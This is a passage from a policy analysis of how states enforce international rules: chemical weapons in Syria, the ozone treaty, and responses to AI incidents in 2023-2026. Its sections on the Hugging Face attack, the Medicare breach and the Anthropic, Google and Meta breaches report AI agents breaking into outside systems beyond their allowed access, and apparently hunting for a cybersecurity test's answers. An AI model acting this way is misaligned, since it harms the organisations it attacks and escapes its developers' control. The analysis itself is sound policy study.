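Syria did not join the Chemical Weapons Convention until 2013. On 21 August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus, and more than 1,400 by an American estimate. Barack Obama had called chemical attacks a red line, and he prepared to strike Syria. Russia then proposed that Syria surrender its chemical weapons, and Syria joined the convention within weeks. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and ships had removed the last of them by June 2014. Specialists destroyed about 600 tonnes on an American ship at sea and most of the rest at plants in Finland, Germany, Britain and the United States.

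A selective threat had brought Syria into a comprehensive treaty, and the treaty's inspectors removed far more than air strikes could have. But Syria hadn't declared everything. The Congressional Research Service's *Security of Weapons of Mass Destruction (WMD)-Related Materials in the Iran Conflict* records that the government possessed and used chemical weapons during the civil war, which lasted until 2024. The Global Public Policy Institute in Berlin counted 336 chemical attacks up to early 2019 and blamed the government and its allies for about 98% of them. Most of the attacks came after Ghouta, and many involved chlorine, which Syria could legally keep for purposes such as treating water but not use as a weapon.

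In 2015 the Security Council created a joint body with the OPCW to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. It blamed the Syrian government for several chlorine attacks and for the sarin that killed dozens of people in Khan Shaykhun in April 2017, and it blamed the Islamic State group for two attacks with mustard gas. Because Syria had handed over its stockpile, the body's chemists could compare impurities in the Khan Shaykhun samples with those in the government's chemicals, and the impurities matched.

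The Security Council promised in 2013 to impose measures if Syria used chemical weapons again, but when Western governments proposed sanctions in February 2017, Russia and China vetoed them. That autumn Russia also blocked the renewal of the investigators' mandate. In June 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention voted by 82 to 24 to give the OPCW its own team to identify perpetrators. In 2023 this team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped the chlorine that killed 43 people in Douma in April 2018. By then Syria had already lost its voting rights in the organisation.

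The forceful responses came from states that chose to act. In 2017, the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at a Syrian airbase three days after the chemical attack on Khan Shaykhun. In 2018, a week after the attack on Douma, it joined Britain and France in striking three sites connected with chemical weapons. The 2017 strike didn't end the attacks. Reports of them became rare after the 2018 strikes, but by then the government had recaptured most of the rebel areas around Damascus and had less use for gas. The strikes may have helped, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

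The response was a great improvement on that of the 1980s, but it was still narrow. The Syrian government killed far more civilians with ordinary bombs and shells, and no Western government bombed it for that. Responses also depended on how powerful the perpetrator was. After a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union poisoned a former Russian spy in England in 2018, more than 20 countries expelled Russian diplomats, but nobody proposed a strike.

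### Enforcing the ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, above all the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. The ozone layer shields people from ultraviolet light, so every state had something to gain from protecting it, and every state has joined. Chesterman calls the protocol arguably the most successful environmental agreement in history.

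The Montreal Protocol brought in reluctant states partly by restricting trade with countries outside it. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also agreed to restrict imports of their products containing CFCs, such as refrigerators. A country that stayed out risked losing both its supplies and its export markets, and the risk grew as others joined. A non-member could avoid the restrictions by showing that it met the protocol's targets, so the penalty depended more on what a country did than on whether it had joined.

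The other feature was a fund, financed by richer members, that from 1991 paid poorer states' additional costs of switching, such as the cost of converting a refrigerator factory to a new coolant. Poorer states also had ten extra years to comply. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the fund's governing committee. China and India joined the treaty only after governments had agreed to create the fund, which has since approved more than $4 billion in grants.

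Members of the Montreal Protocol have usually treated failure to comply as a practical problem. When Russia admitted in 1995 that it would miss the deadline for ending CFC production, they restricted its exports of the chemicals, and donors paid to close its plants. This worked partly because compliance was cheap. Chemical companies could sell substitutes, and American officials had estimated in the 1980s that a phase-out would benefit the United States far more than it cost, even if no other country acted. The protocol therefore required less sacrifice from some members than its results suggest. Downs and colleagues make the same point about treaties with good compliance.

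A serious breach came to light in 2018. All members should have stopped making CFC-11, used in insulating foam, by 2010. The chemical breaks down in the air at a known rate, so scientists can work out how much is being released. Without new emissions, the total would fall by roughly 2% a year, so a fall of only 1% means that emissions are replacing the other 1%. The American atmospheric scientist Stephen Montzka and his colleagues reported that the decline had slowed by half since 2012, and that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year. No country had reported production that could explain the increase.

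To find the source, investigators from the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, spoke to foam companies in China, and 18 of them admitted to using CFC-11 because it was cheaper than the legal alternative. In 2019 scientists combined measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of the wind and traced 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. They couldn't trace the rest, partly because few stations cover other regions.

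China's government inspected foam makers, closed illegal plants and prosecuted offenders. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their level before the increase. No other state had to impose sanctions. Publicity seems to have been enough because China's leaders had no stake in the illegal trade, had accepted the rule, and controlled the territory where the factories stood.

### Which of these advantages AI shares

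| What helped | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | CFCs | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible facilities | Reactors, less so hidden enrichment plants | Declared stocks, less so small workshops | Large producers, less so foam makers | Large data centres, but not copied models |
| Few suppliers | Yes | No, many ingredients are common | Yes, for the first producers | Yes, for advanced chips |
| Available substitutes | Nuclear power without weapons, allies' protection | Conventional weapons | New coolants and foams | Depends on how much a rule forbids |
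| Attributable use | Yes, in most cases | Often, with samples | By region, from the air | Often difficult |

Belfield makes the best case that AI resembles nuclear technology. Training a frontier model takes huge, expensive installations that are easy to see, and he expects that by 2030 the largest training run could need about 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people. Many steps in making advanced chips have only one to three suppliers worldwide, while each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59. A state also can't rely on a stockpile of chips for as long as it could on a stockpile of uranium, because new generations soon make old chips uncompetitive. A country cut off from supplies would therefore fall behind within a few years.

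Belfield acknowledges that all this depends on continued progress through ever larger training runs. Better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, would weaken the comparison. He also accepts the objection that a finished model is intangible. An inspector can tell what uranium enriched to 90% is for, but not what a chip is for. Controls on chips could also provoke the complaint that non-nuclear states make about the NPT, that a few countries have reserved a dangerous capability for themselves.

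Whether AI resembles CFCs in having substitutes depends on the rule. Nobody has a substitute for frontier AI as a whole, so a general ban would require states to give up something very valuable. They would give up much less under a rule against releasing untested models, because developers could sell tested models instead, which is closer to replacing one coolant with another. Chesterman reports that the legal scholar Matthijs Maas doubts that bans on AI techniques would work, since most techniques also have harmless uses. Prohibitions on particular harms have worked better historically, but states must first agree on what the harm is.

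AI compares worst with sarin on attribution. An AI system leaves no residue that links it reliably to one government's stockpile, and an attacker can run a copied model on rented computers abroad. Chesterman wants minimal transparency rules so that people can trace what an AI system does back to a person, company or state. One way to do this, based on the case of Syria's stockpile, would be to make developers give inspectors reference copies of their models before release. Investigators might then be able to match an attack to a model, though they would still have to find out who had been running it.

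Researchers disagree about whether governments share a view of the danger. Belfield wrote in 2024 that the leading states agreed to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security, though scientists had reached no consensus on the risks of future systems. Chesterman sees no consensus and little willingness to coordinate, and he thinks major new institutions usually follow a catastrophe, as the IAEA followed Hiroshima. He acknowledges that worries about AI and cybersecurity were starting to change attitudes in mid-2026. His example of states acting quickly is the Montreal Protocol, but in that case they could measure the hole in the ozone layer.

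The foam makers may be the most relevant precedent for the hospitals in C. Like criminals running a copied model, they were small, scattered and hard to see, but scientists could detect their emissions from another country, and a single government could close them down. An attack on a hospital produces no emissions for other countries to detect, so C would need its own investigators or somebody else's. It would then need help from whichever governments controlled the computers, and the criminals could switch to other computers much faster than a factory could move.

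## How states have responded to particular AI deployments

In most of the well-known cases of AI harm since 2023, governments learned of the harm from users, journalists, victims or the developers, and then decided how to respond. Several of these cases were still open in December 2026.

### ChatGPT and DeepSeek in Italy

On 20 March 2023 a fault in ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. Ten days later Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. The Garante objected to the leak, and also said that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on such a scale to train its models and no way of keeping out children. OpenAI blocked Italian users and negotiated. By 28 April it had added a clearer privacy notice, an age check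 and a form for Europeans who didn't want it to train on their data, and ChatGPT returned to Italy. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, a penalty the company called disproportionate.

Italy had leverage because OpenAI wanted access to its market and European privacy law already gave the Garante the power to act. The Garante acted for Italian residents, but people in other European countries whose regulators had not yet intervened could also use the new form.

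DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released its R1 model on 20 January 2025, and its free app soon topped the download charts. On 28 January the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, asked what data the company collected and whether it stored them in China. DeepSeek replied that it didn't operate in Italy and that European law didn't apply to it. On 30 January the Garante ordered it to stop processing Italians' data. The app had already disappeared from Italian app stores. The order couldn't restrict the model itself, which DeepSeek had published for anyone to copy.

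Other governments worried more that their own secrets might reach the Chinese state. Australia, Taiwan and several American states and federal agencies banned the DeepSeek app from official devices, though none had announced an actual loss. Australia did so on 4 February, 15 days after the release, on advice from its security agencies. In South Korea, DeepSeek suspended new downloads in mid-February at the request of the privacy regulator, which later found that the company had sent users' data abroad without their consent. Downloads resumed in late April, after DeepSeek had changed its policies.

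### Sexualised images from Grok

In late December 2025, users of the social network X found that they could use Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to edit photographs of people so that they appeared undressed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about three million sexualised images in 11 days, and that about 23,000 of them appeared to show children.

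On 2 January 2026 India's government gave X 72 hours to deal with the images, and French ministers reported them to prosecutors. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, Malaysia a day later, and the Philippines within the week. The British regulator Ofcom opened a formal investigation on 12 January, and the European Commission did the same on 26 January.

On 14 January X announced that it had stopped Grok's account on the network from editing photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothes, for all users. It also announced that it had stopped users from generating such images in countries where the law forbids them. This second restriction resembles the settlement in the hospital example that blocks attacks only on addresses in B. It protects people even less reliably, because it depends on where the user is. A woman in Jakarta would remain exposed to a user in a country without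 such a law. Reporters also found that Grok still produced sexualised images of people weeks later. The three Asian governments had nevertheless restored access by the beginning of February, after X gave them assurances.

The affair also led to a general EU ban, which took effect in December 2026, on systems that make sexualised images of identifiable people without their consent. According to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*, the Commission also asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were protecting their users from such tools. These requests can lead to investigations and fines, but they don't imply that a company has broken the law.

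The ban will matter only if officials enforce it, and their record with an older law suggests that enforcement could be slow. The Commission has policed large online platforms under the Digital Services Act since April 2023. inSüdthüringen's *Soziale Medien* reports that by early December 2026 the Commission had made preliminary findings of a breach in 20 cases but had fined only three firms. One was X, but its €120 million fine predates the Grok investigation and concerned other matters, such as its paid blue ticks. The Commission tells critics that its decisions must stand up in court and that it wants better services more than penalties.

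### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face began on 9 July 2026 and consisted of about 17,600 actions, according to Stegmüller's *Hugging-Face-Hack*. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), citing a later court complaint, reports that about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The agents opened five customer datasets. Hugging Face concluded that they were looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the company, told the BBC that it didn't know at first where the attack came from (reported in Romanian in Mediafax's *Compania atacată de un agent AI scăpat de sub control*).

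OpenAI announced on 21 July that its own models were responsible. Hugging Face, the victim, responded before any government did. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, flew to San Francisco to meet OpenAI. Shah (2026) reports in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency* that Delangue demanded complete records of what the agents had done and asked for $100 million in computing resources to strengthen the defences of Hugging Face's users. OpenAI promised a technical report and published it in August.

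Congress took longer to respond. On 10 September, 51 days after OpenAI's announcement, Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the Republican senator Josh Hawley had opened an investigation. Hawley gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer 16 questions and called it reckless that testing had continued after the company detected the behaviour, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*.

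The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* cites a person with knowledge of the inquiry who said the agency had taken its first steps before OpenAI's announcement, so the attack can't have been the original reason for the investigation. A senior official said that the attack had made the matter more urgent, and that the agency would demand information and compel executives to testify (Mint's *FTC launches probe into OpenAI, Anthropic over ‘rogue’ AI agents*).

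The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, rejects the idea that AI agents break loose by themselves and thinks the people who build or use them can be responsible. This view makes existing law easier to apply, and it suits an administration that has avoided new rules because it wants to win a race with China. But the FTC can act only on unfair or deceptive practices, and in early October it had not said whether it had found any (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*).

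California went furthest when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November for unfair business practices and for creating a public nuisance, meaning a harm to rights that a community shares. Bonta says OpenAI admitted to his investigators that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, though it had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* cautions that these are the company's own reports, not confirmed cyberattacks, and that no court has yet ruled on the claims.

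The penalties Bonta requests are small, at $2,500 per violation for each of the two OpenAI entities he named. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000. OpenAI says it spends more than $500,000 a day reviewing past incidents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. A court could find many more violations, for instance by counting misleading statements separately, but the other remedies probably still matter more. Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change how it works and give up any profits from the practices he objects to, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

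The European Commission's AI Office gained enforcement powers under the new AI Act on 2 August. It asked the leading developers about their security, their use of outside testers and how they monitor models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but officials found these insufficient, according to a Euronews report cited in Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). On 6 November the office asked both companies how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe, which models had caused them and what the companies had changed since. Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* takes this list from an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge. In the same interview she admitted that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, even though companies must report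 them (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). She also thought companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing.

Bloomberg News reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies as early as that month (Newpost.gr, *Bloomberg*, 2026). The companies may contest the proceedings, because lawyers disagree about whether the act covers a model that is still being tested.

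### The Australian Medicare portal

In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's national health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. OpenAI says it saw no patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November:

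| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach by this date |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | The agency's staff notice the email almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the flaw and takes the portal offline |
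| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the AI Safety Institute learn of the breach |

The portal stayed online for 88 days after the breach, and OpenAI did not send its email until 83 days had passed. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. He apologised and agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

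The documents also show that officials worried about publicity. On 18 September a member of the minister's staff read that OpenAI was disclosing six other incidents overseas and asked whether the company would disclose this one too. The agency's head of information security said he would ask OpenAI to agree not to publish anything without mutual consent. A briefing for the minister that day described the breach as "low impact" and without regulatory implications.

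The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the breaches in late September. By 6 October the chair of the inquiry was calling the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable", and the government had set up a task force. It has since been considering whether the agent's actions broke Australian law and whether to make reporting of AI security incidents mandatory, which OpenAI says it would welcome. It may also introduce an AI safety law in 2027. The facts had hardly changed since the briefing in September, so publicity probably explains much of the difference in response. It can't explain all of it, because the minister had asked for an urgent meeting on 17 September, before the public knew about the breaches.

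Australia had not penalised OpenAI by the time of the hearing. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) notes that the government is keen for American AI companies to invest in research in Australia. The government also had few direct ways to stop the agent. The model was unreleased, so banning its sale in Australia would have achieved nothing.

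### Breaches by Anthropic, Google and Meta models

Other developers besides OpenAI also lost control of their models. Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three outside organisations, in one case as early as April. Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company during a test. Meta blamed Irregular, the firm running the test, for mistakenly leaving the model connected to the internet. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that Virkkunen also named Google DeepMind when she listed developers whose agents had caused incidents.

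Officials targeted fewer companies as their actions became more severe. The FTC's investigation covers the industry. The agency sent its first questions to all the leading developers, but its second set only to OpenAI and Anthropic. California has sued only OpenAI. A company spokesman told CBS News (*California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*) that the state "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem every major laboratory has identified.

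### AI in the wars in Gaza and Ukraine

In the military cases, a state is usually the user, so nobody has to ask whether a government controlled a private developer. Governments have still responded less to these cases than to the chatbots.

In November 2023, the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and its partner Local Call began reporting that the Israeli army was using AI systems to choose targets in Gaza. In April 2024 they described a system called Lavender. Israeli intelligence officers told them it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said the system was wrong about a tenth of the time and that they often spent about 20 seconds checking a name. If both figures are right, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 people. The army denied using AI to identify militants and said its systems only helped analysts compare information. Outsiders haven't been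 able to check either account properly.

On 5 April 2024 the United Nations Human Rights Council condemned the use of AI in military decisions that might contribute to international crimes, in a wider resolution on Gaza. The United States and Germany were among the six members that voted against it. Several governments, including Britain, later restricted arms sales to Israel. Britain suspended about 30 of its 350 export licences that September. These governments were responding to Israel's general conduct of the war, and none is known to have imposed a measure aimed at Israel's targeting software. The Security Council, where the United States has a veto, has not done so either.

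Microsoft did act on a related case. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of millions of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Some of the outlets' sources said the unit had used the calls to prepare air strikes. Microsoft commissioned an outside review nine days later. On 25 September it cut off the unit's access to some cloud storage and AI services, because its terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. Microsoft also had its own reasons to act, since employees had been protesting for months and some shareholders were asking questions.

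Microsoft's decision took effect at once and needed no vote or treaty, but it was narrow, and the Israeli military kept other Microsoft services. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data elsewhere soon after the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud. A supplier that withdraws its product can't stop the customer from finding a less scrupulous competitor.

In Ukraine, both armies use drones whose software can keep following a target after jamming has cut the operator's connection. Western governments have imposed sanctions on Russian drone makers, including ZALA, which makes the Lancet attack drone. Germany has meanwhile paid for thousands of AI-equipped drones for Ukraine. This is consistent with Chesterman's observation that many governments quietly accept Ukraine's autonomous weapons.

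These governments could defend treating Russia and Ukraine differently because Russia invaded and Ukraine is defending itself. That reason would justify the same sanctions even if Russian drones had no AI, so the sanctions are very weak evidence of whether governments consider autonomous targeting dangerous. Investigators would struggle to apply a rule limited to autonomous targeting, because a drone's wreckage seldom shows whether a person or a program made the final choice. UN talks on autonomous weapons have not yet produced a treaty requiring anyone to determine this.

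### American controls on chips

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. The Commerce Department said then that China could use the chips to develop weapons, speed up military decisions and abuse human rights. The restrictions were meant to prevent harm by limiting the computing power available to a rival's developers, whereas most responses to AI follow a harm or an accident.

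The controls have changed often:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2023 | Restrictions extend to slower chips that Nvidia, the main supplier, had designed for China |
| April 2025 | The H20, a weaker chip made for China, needs a licence |
| August 2025 | H20 sales may go ahead if the US government receives 15% of the revenue |
| November 2025 | A new rule covering subsidiaries of restricted firms is suspended for a year as part of a trade truce |
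| December 2025 | President Trump says Nvidia may sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese buyers, with 25% going to the government |
| January 2026 | The Commerce Department begins to consider H200 licences case by case, with outside testing and a limit on volume |

In June 2026 the department tightened its controls on models, with the licence order that led Anthropic to shut down two of them.

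Danger alone doesn't easily explain why the controls restricted the H20 in April 2025 but allowed sales of the H200 eight months later. Taking a share of the revenue from chip sales doesn't make the chips safer. The truce also suggests other motives, because a government doesn't normally trade away a safety rule for commercial concessions. The controls don't depend on how carefully a buyer tests its models either, so a careless developer in an allied country can obtain chips that a careful one in China can't.

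Defenders of the controls can reply that danger and rivalry are hard to separate, because the danger the United States named in 2022 was a rival's military. Supporters of the looser policy argue that selling American chips to Chinese developers keeps them dependent on those chips and slows the growth of Chinese competitors such as Huawei. By that argument, loosening the controls was another way to manage the same threat. Both replies have some merit, but they are about who holds a capability. Rivalry explains the direction of the controls better than danger does, and commercial bargaining explains much of their timing.

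The order to Anthropic comes closer to being based on danger, since it named two models and applied to every foreigner, including citizens of allies, though the order itself didn't cover Americans. The restriction stopped a model's use worldwide because the federal government might have lost control over who used it. By contrast, an actual attack on Hugging Face, a company operating in the United States, led to questions.

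### The cases side by side

The table counts days from the first public report of a harm or, where governments were responding to a risk, from the product's release. For the Medicare breach, it counts from OpenAI's email.

| Harm | Place of harm | Developer's home state | Who responded | Their interest | Instrument | Days to first action | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's data leak and data collection | Italy | United States | Italy | Residents' privacy | Order to stop processing data | 10 | Service changed and returned within a month |
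| DeepSeek's data collection | Italy | China | Italy | Residents' privacy | Questions, then a blocking order | 8 | No settlement like OpenAI's |
| Possible leaks through DeepSeek | Australia | China | Australia | Official secrets | Ban on government devices | 15 | Agencies had to remove the app |
| Grok's sexualised images | Many countries | United States | India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Britain, the EU and others | Residents' dignity and local law | Demands, blocks, investigations | About 9 | Partial limits by X, later an EU ban on such tools |
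| Attack on Hugging Face | United States | United States | US senator, FTC, California, the EU | Consumers and security at home | Questions and a lawsuit | 51 at most | Lawsuit undecided |
| Medicare breach | Australia | United States | Australia | Public data and trust | Portal shutdown, inquiry, task force | 5 | Apology, new rules under discussion |
| Breaches by Anthropic, Google and Meta models | Several outside organisations | United States | FTC and the EU | Consumers and security at home | Requests for information | Unclear | No finding announced |
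| Reported AI targeting | Gaza | Israel | UN Human Rights Council | Civilian protection, mixed with members' alliances | Condemnation | 127 | No known change |
| Storage of Palestinians' calls | Gaza and the West Bank | United States (cloud provider) | Microsoft | Reputation, staff and shareholders | Review, then withdrawal of services | 9 | Unit lost some services |
| Drones with autonomous targeting | Ukraine and Russia | Both countries and their suppliers | Western governments | Ukraine's defence | Sanctions on Russia, drones for Ukraine | No action on autonomy itself | Both sides still use them |
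| Possible military use of AI | No particular place | China | United States | Military and commercial lead | Export controls | Acted in advance | Repeated loosening and tightening |

The day counts are useful for comparing similar steps, but they don't all measure the same thing. A request for information is much easier to issue than a ban, and the count for Hugging Face is a maximum because the European Commission may have sent its first questions in August.

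### Similar harms and different responses

Italy's two cases are the best evidence that a standing rule can produce even treatment. The Garante applied the same privacy law to OpenAI, an American company, and DeepSeek, a Chinese one, and it first acted after 10 days in one case and 8 in the other. The outcomes differed mainly because OpenAI negotiated and DeepSeek denied that the law applied to it, a difference that could be defended to the users of either company.

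Australia's treatment of DeepSeek and OpenAI looks much less even-handed. It banned DeepSeek from government devices as a precaution, but when an OpenAI agent broke into a government website, Australia demanded explanations and began to consider new rules. It was equally able to act in both cases, and the known harm was greater in the second. The most obvious explanation is that OpenAI is from the United States, Australia's main ally, while DeepSeek is from China.

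But the two measures address different problems. Officials who type secrets into a foreign app may be sending them to its owner every day, and a ban stops that. Chinese law can also require companies to help the country's intelligence services. Banning ChatGPT from the same devices would not have restrained an internal research agent in California. A fairer test is whether Australia would have accepted an apology if a Chinese company's agent had opened the Medicare files. That seems unlikely, though nobody can know.

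OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out for enforcement has some basis, because Anthropic and Meta models also broke into outside organisations. Bonta could answer that no other known attack involved 700 agents, and that his case is partly about the gap between 80 incidents and the 27 that OpenAI disclosed. Brilmayer would accept reasons of this kind, because they concern how strongly the justification applies. They would become less convincing if investigators found a similar gap at another company and California did nothing about it.

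States responded faster to Grok than to the attack on Hugging Face. India demanded action over Grok about nine days after the images began to spread, and two governments blocked it about a week later. After OpenAI admitted to the attack on Hugging Face, Congress took 51 days to send questions. Ordinary people could see Grok's images on their phones and recognise their neighbours in them, whereas the attack needed weeks of technical investigation. Governments could also block Grok because it was a public service, unlike the agents that attacked Hugging Face. The seriousness of the harm doesn't seem to explain the difference, since both were serious in different ways.

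### Interest, capability or publicity

Self-interest fits the pattern of state responses best, as it does in the hospital example. Every government that imposed a binding measure in these cases was protecting its own residents, institutions or strategic position. None penalised a developer solely because of harm to people in another country. The Human Rights Council's members come closest to an exception, but they only had to vote for a text.

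Measures that a state takes in its own interest may still benefit other countries. Bonta's complaint cites the breaches of Australian government websites as evidence against OpenAI. If a court orders the company to contain its agents, the order will protect Australians as well as Californians, though Australia has no part in the case. OpenAI's form for objecting to the use of personal data also became available outside Italy. Such benefits depend on the developer making the same change everywhere, which X did only in part.

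A state's interests include avoiding retaliation for its response. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) describes how the Trump administration planned tariffs and other countermeasures against foreign digital rules that harm American companies, and lobbied against the implementation of the EU's AI Act. A government that restricts a Chinese app runs no such risk with Washington. The threat hasn't deterred every government, since Indonesia and Malaysia blocked an American chatbot within weeks and the European Commission is preparing to act against two American laboratories. The pressure may have made other governments' responses milder or slower, but a government that stayed silent for this reason would be unlikely to say so.

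Capability mostly explains which measure a state chooses. Any government that can instruct its internet providers can block a chatbot, so Indonesia could respond to Grok as forcefully as a much richer country. Hardly any government except the United States can stop a model that its developer runs internally, because the developers and their data centres are subject to US law. Capability also includes noticing harm, and even a wealthy state like Australia depended on an email for that. But capability doesn't explain restraint very well, since the United States could have imposed much harsher measures on OpenAI after July 2026.

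Publicity seems to matter more for AI deployments than it did in Binder's study of the Security Council, where media attention made no consistent difference. The Council already knows about most wars, whereas officials often learn of harm from AI through the same reports as everyone else, so publicity can make a response possible. It is clearly not enough by itself. The reports on Gaza drew worldwide attention but led to almost no measures against the targeting systems, because the governments with the most influence over Israel had little interest in imposing any.

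The sample contains only cases that became public, so it can't show how much publicity matters. Suppose AI systems cause 100 breaches and 20 become known, and governments act on 15 of those 20 and on one of the other 80. A table of known cases would show a response rate of 75%, although the true rate is 16%, and it would contain no secret cases for comparison. The Medicare documents are unusually valuable because they record what officials thought before the public knew.

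The cases also aren't independent. OpenAI found the Australian breach while reviewing its records after the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic and Meta made their disclosures after OpenAI did. One incident thus led to several rows of the table. The rows also describe very different harms, and most come from countries with an active press or strong regulators. A different set of 11 cases might show a somewhat different pattern.

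By October 2026, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about security incidents involving its agents. The public knows of official responses to only a few of these incidents. Tracing what happened to all of the organisations, including those in countries that could do little on their own, would be a far better test of how interests shape states' responses than the famous cases.

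## What universal commitments on AI have achieved

No treaty written for AI binds every state, so the governments in those cases relied on their own laws or on persuasion. Since 2023, diplomats have produced one convention, two United Nations bodies, a series of declarations and a promise to draft rules on autonomous weapons. The same questions apply to each: whom it binds, what triggers action, how anyone checks compliance, what the consequences of a breach are, and what it leaves out.

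Most states had little part in the early agreements. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the members of the G7, a group of seven wealthy democracies, had joined all seven of the most important AI initiatives, and that about a hundred states had joined none.

### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks a target without anyone approving the strike. A person still activates it, but *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (Anews, 2026) explains that this person may not know exactly what, when or where it will strike. Some of these weapons don't use AI, and many military drones leave the decision to a human pilot.

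States discuss autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 parties. It has separate protocols on particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The laws of war already cover autonomous weapons, since an army has to distinguish civilians from combatants whatever weapons it uses. A new protocol would add specific prohibitions and limits. Before the convention's Review Conference in November 2026, a group of governmental experts had agreed on what rules might contain, but not on whether they should be binding.

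Large majorities in the UN General Assembly, where states can vote, have asked for more. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, backed resolutions on autonomous weapons by 164 votes to 5 in 2023, 161 to 3 in 2024 and 156 to 5 in 2025. The United States supported the first two and opposed the third. In October 2026, 163 of the UN's 193 members (84%) supported a call to negotiate an instrument, according to a statement by the International Committee of the Red Cross in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). But the Assembly can only make recommendations, so even a unanimous vote would not oblige any army to change its weapons.

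### How one state can block a text

The convention's members decide by consensus. The chair presents a text and asks whether anyone objects. Any of the 128 parties can block the text by objecting, whereas only five states can veto a decision in the Security Council. A state that dislikes the text but stays silent lets it through.

A text can fail this way even if very few parties object to it. Suppose each of the 128 parties had a 1% chance of objecting, independently of the others. The chance that nobody objected would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28%. If two-thirds of the parties could adopt the text, it would take 43 objections to stop it, which would practically never happen. Allies coordinate, so real objections aren't independent. A government can also keep quiet about its doubts if it expects Russia to object first, so more governments may oppose a text than openly object to it.

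Negotiators usually try to avoid objections by removing whatever might provoke them, which gives the most reluctant state great influence over the wording. Objections can also use up negotiating time. The News' *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russian objections to procedure forced the chair to cancel several formal meetings. Procedural disputes also kept the conference from reviewing how well members were applying existing rules.

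Requiring consensus is defensible because a protocol binds only the states that accept it, and a ban that the main weapons producers reject would leave their weapons in use. Consensus has also produced real prohibitions. In 1995 the parties banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before armies had begun to use them widely. But armies could easily give up blinding lasers, whereas both sides in Ukraine now depend on partly autonomous drones.

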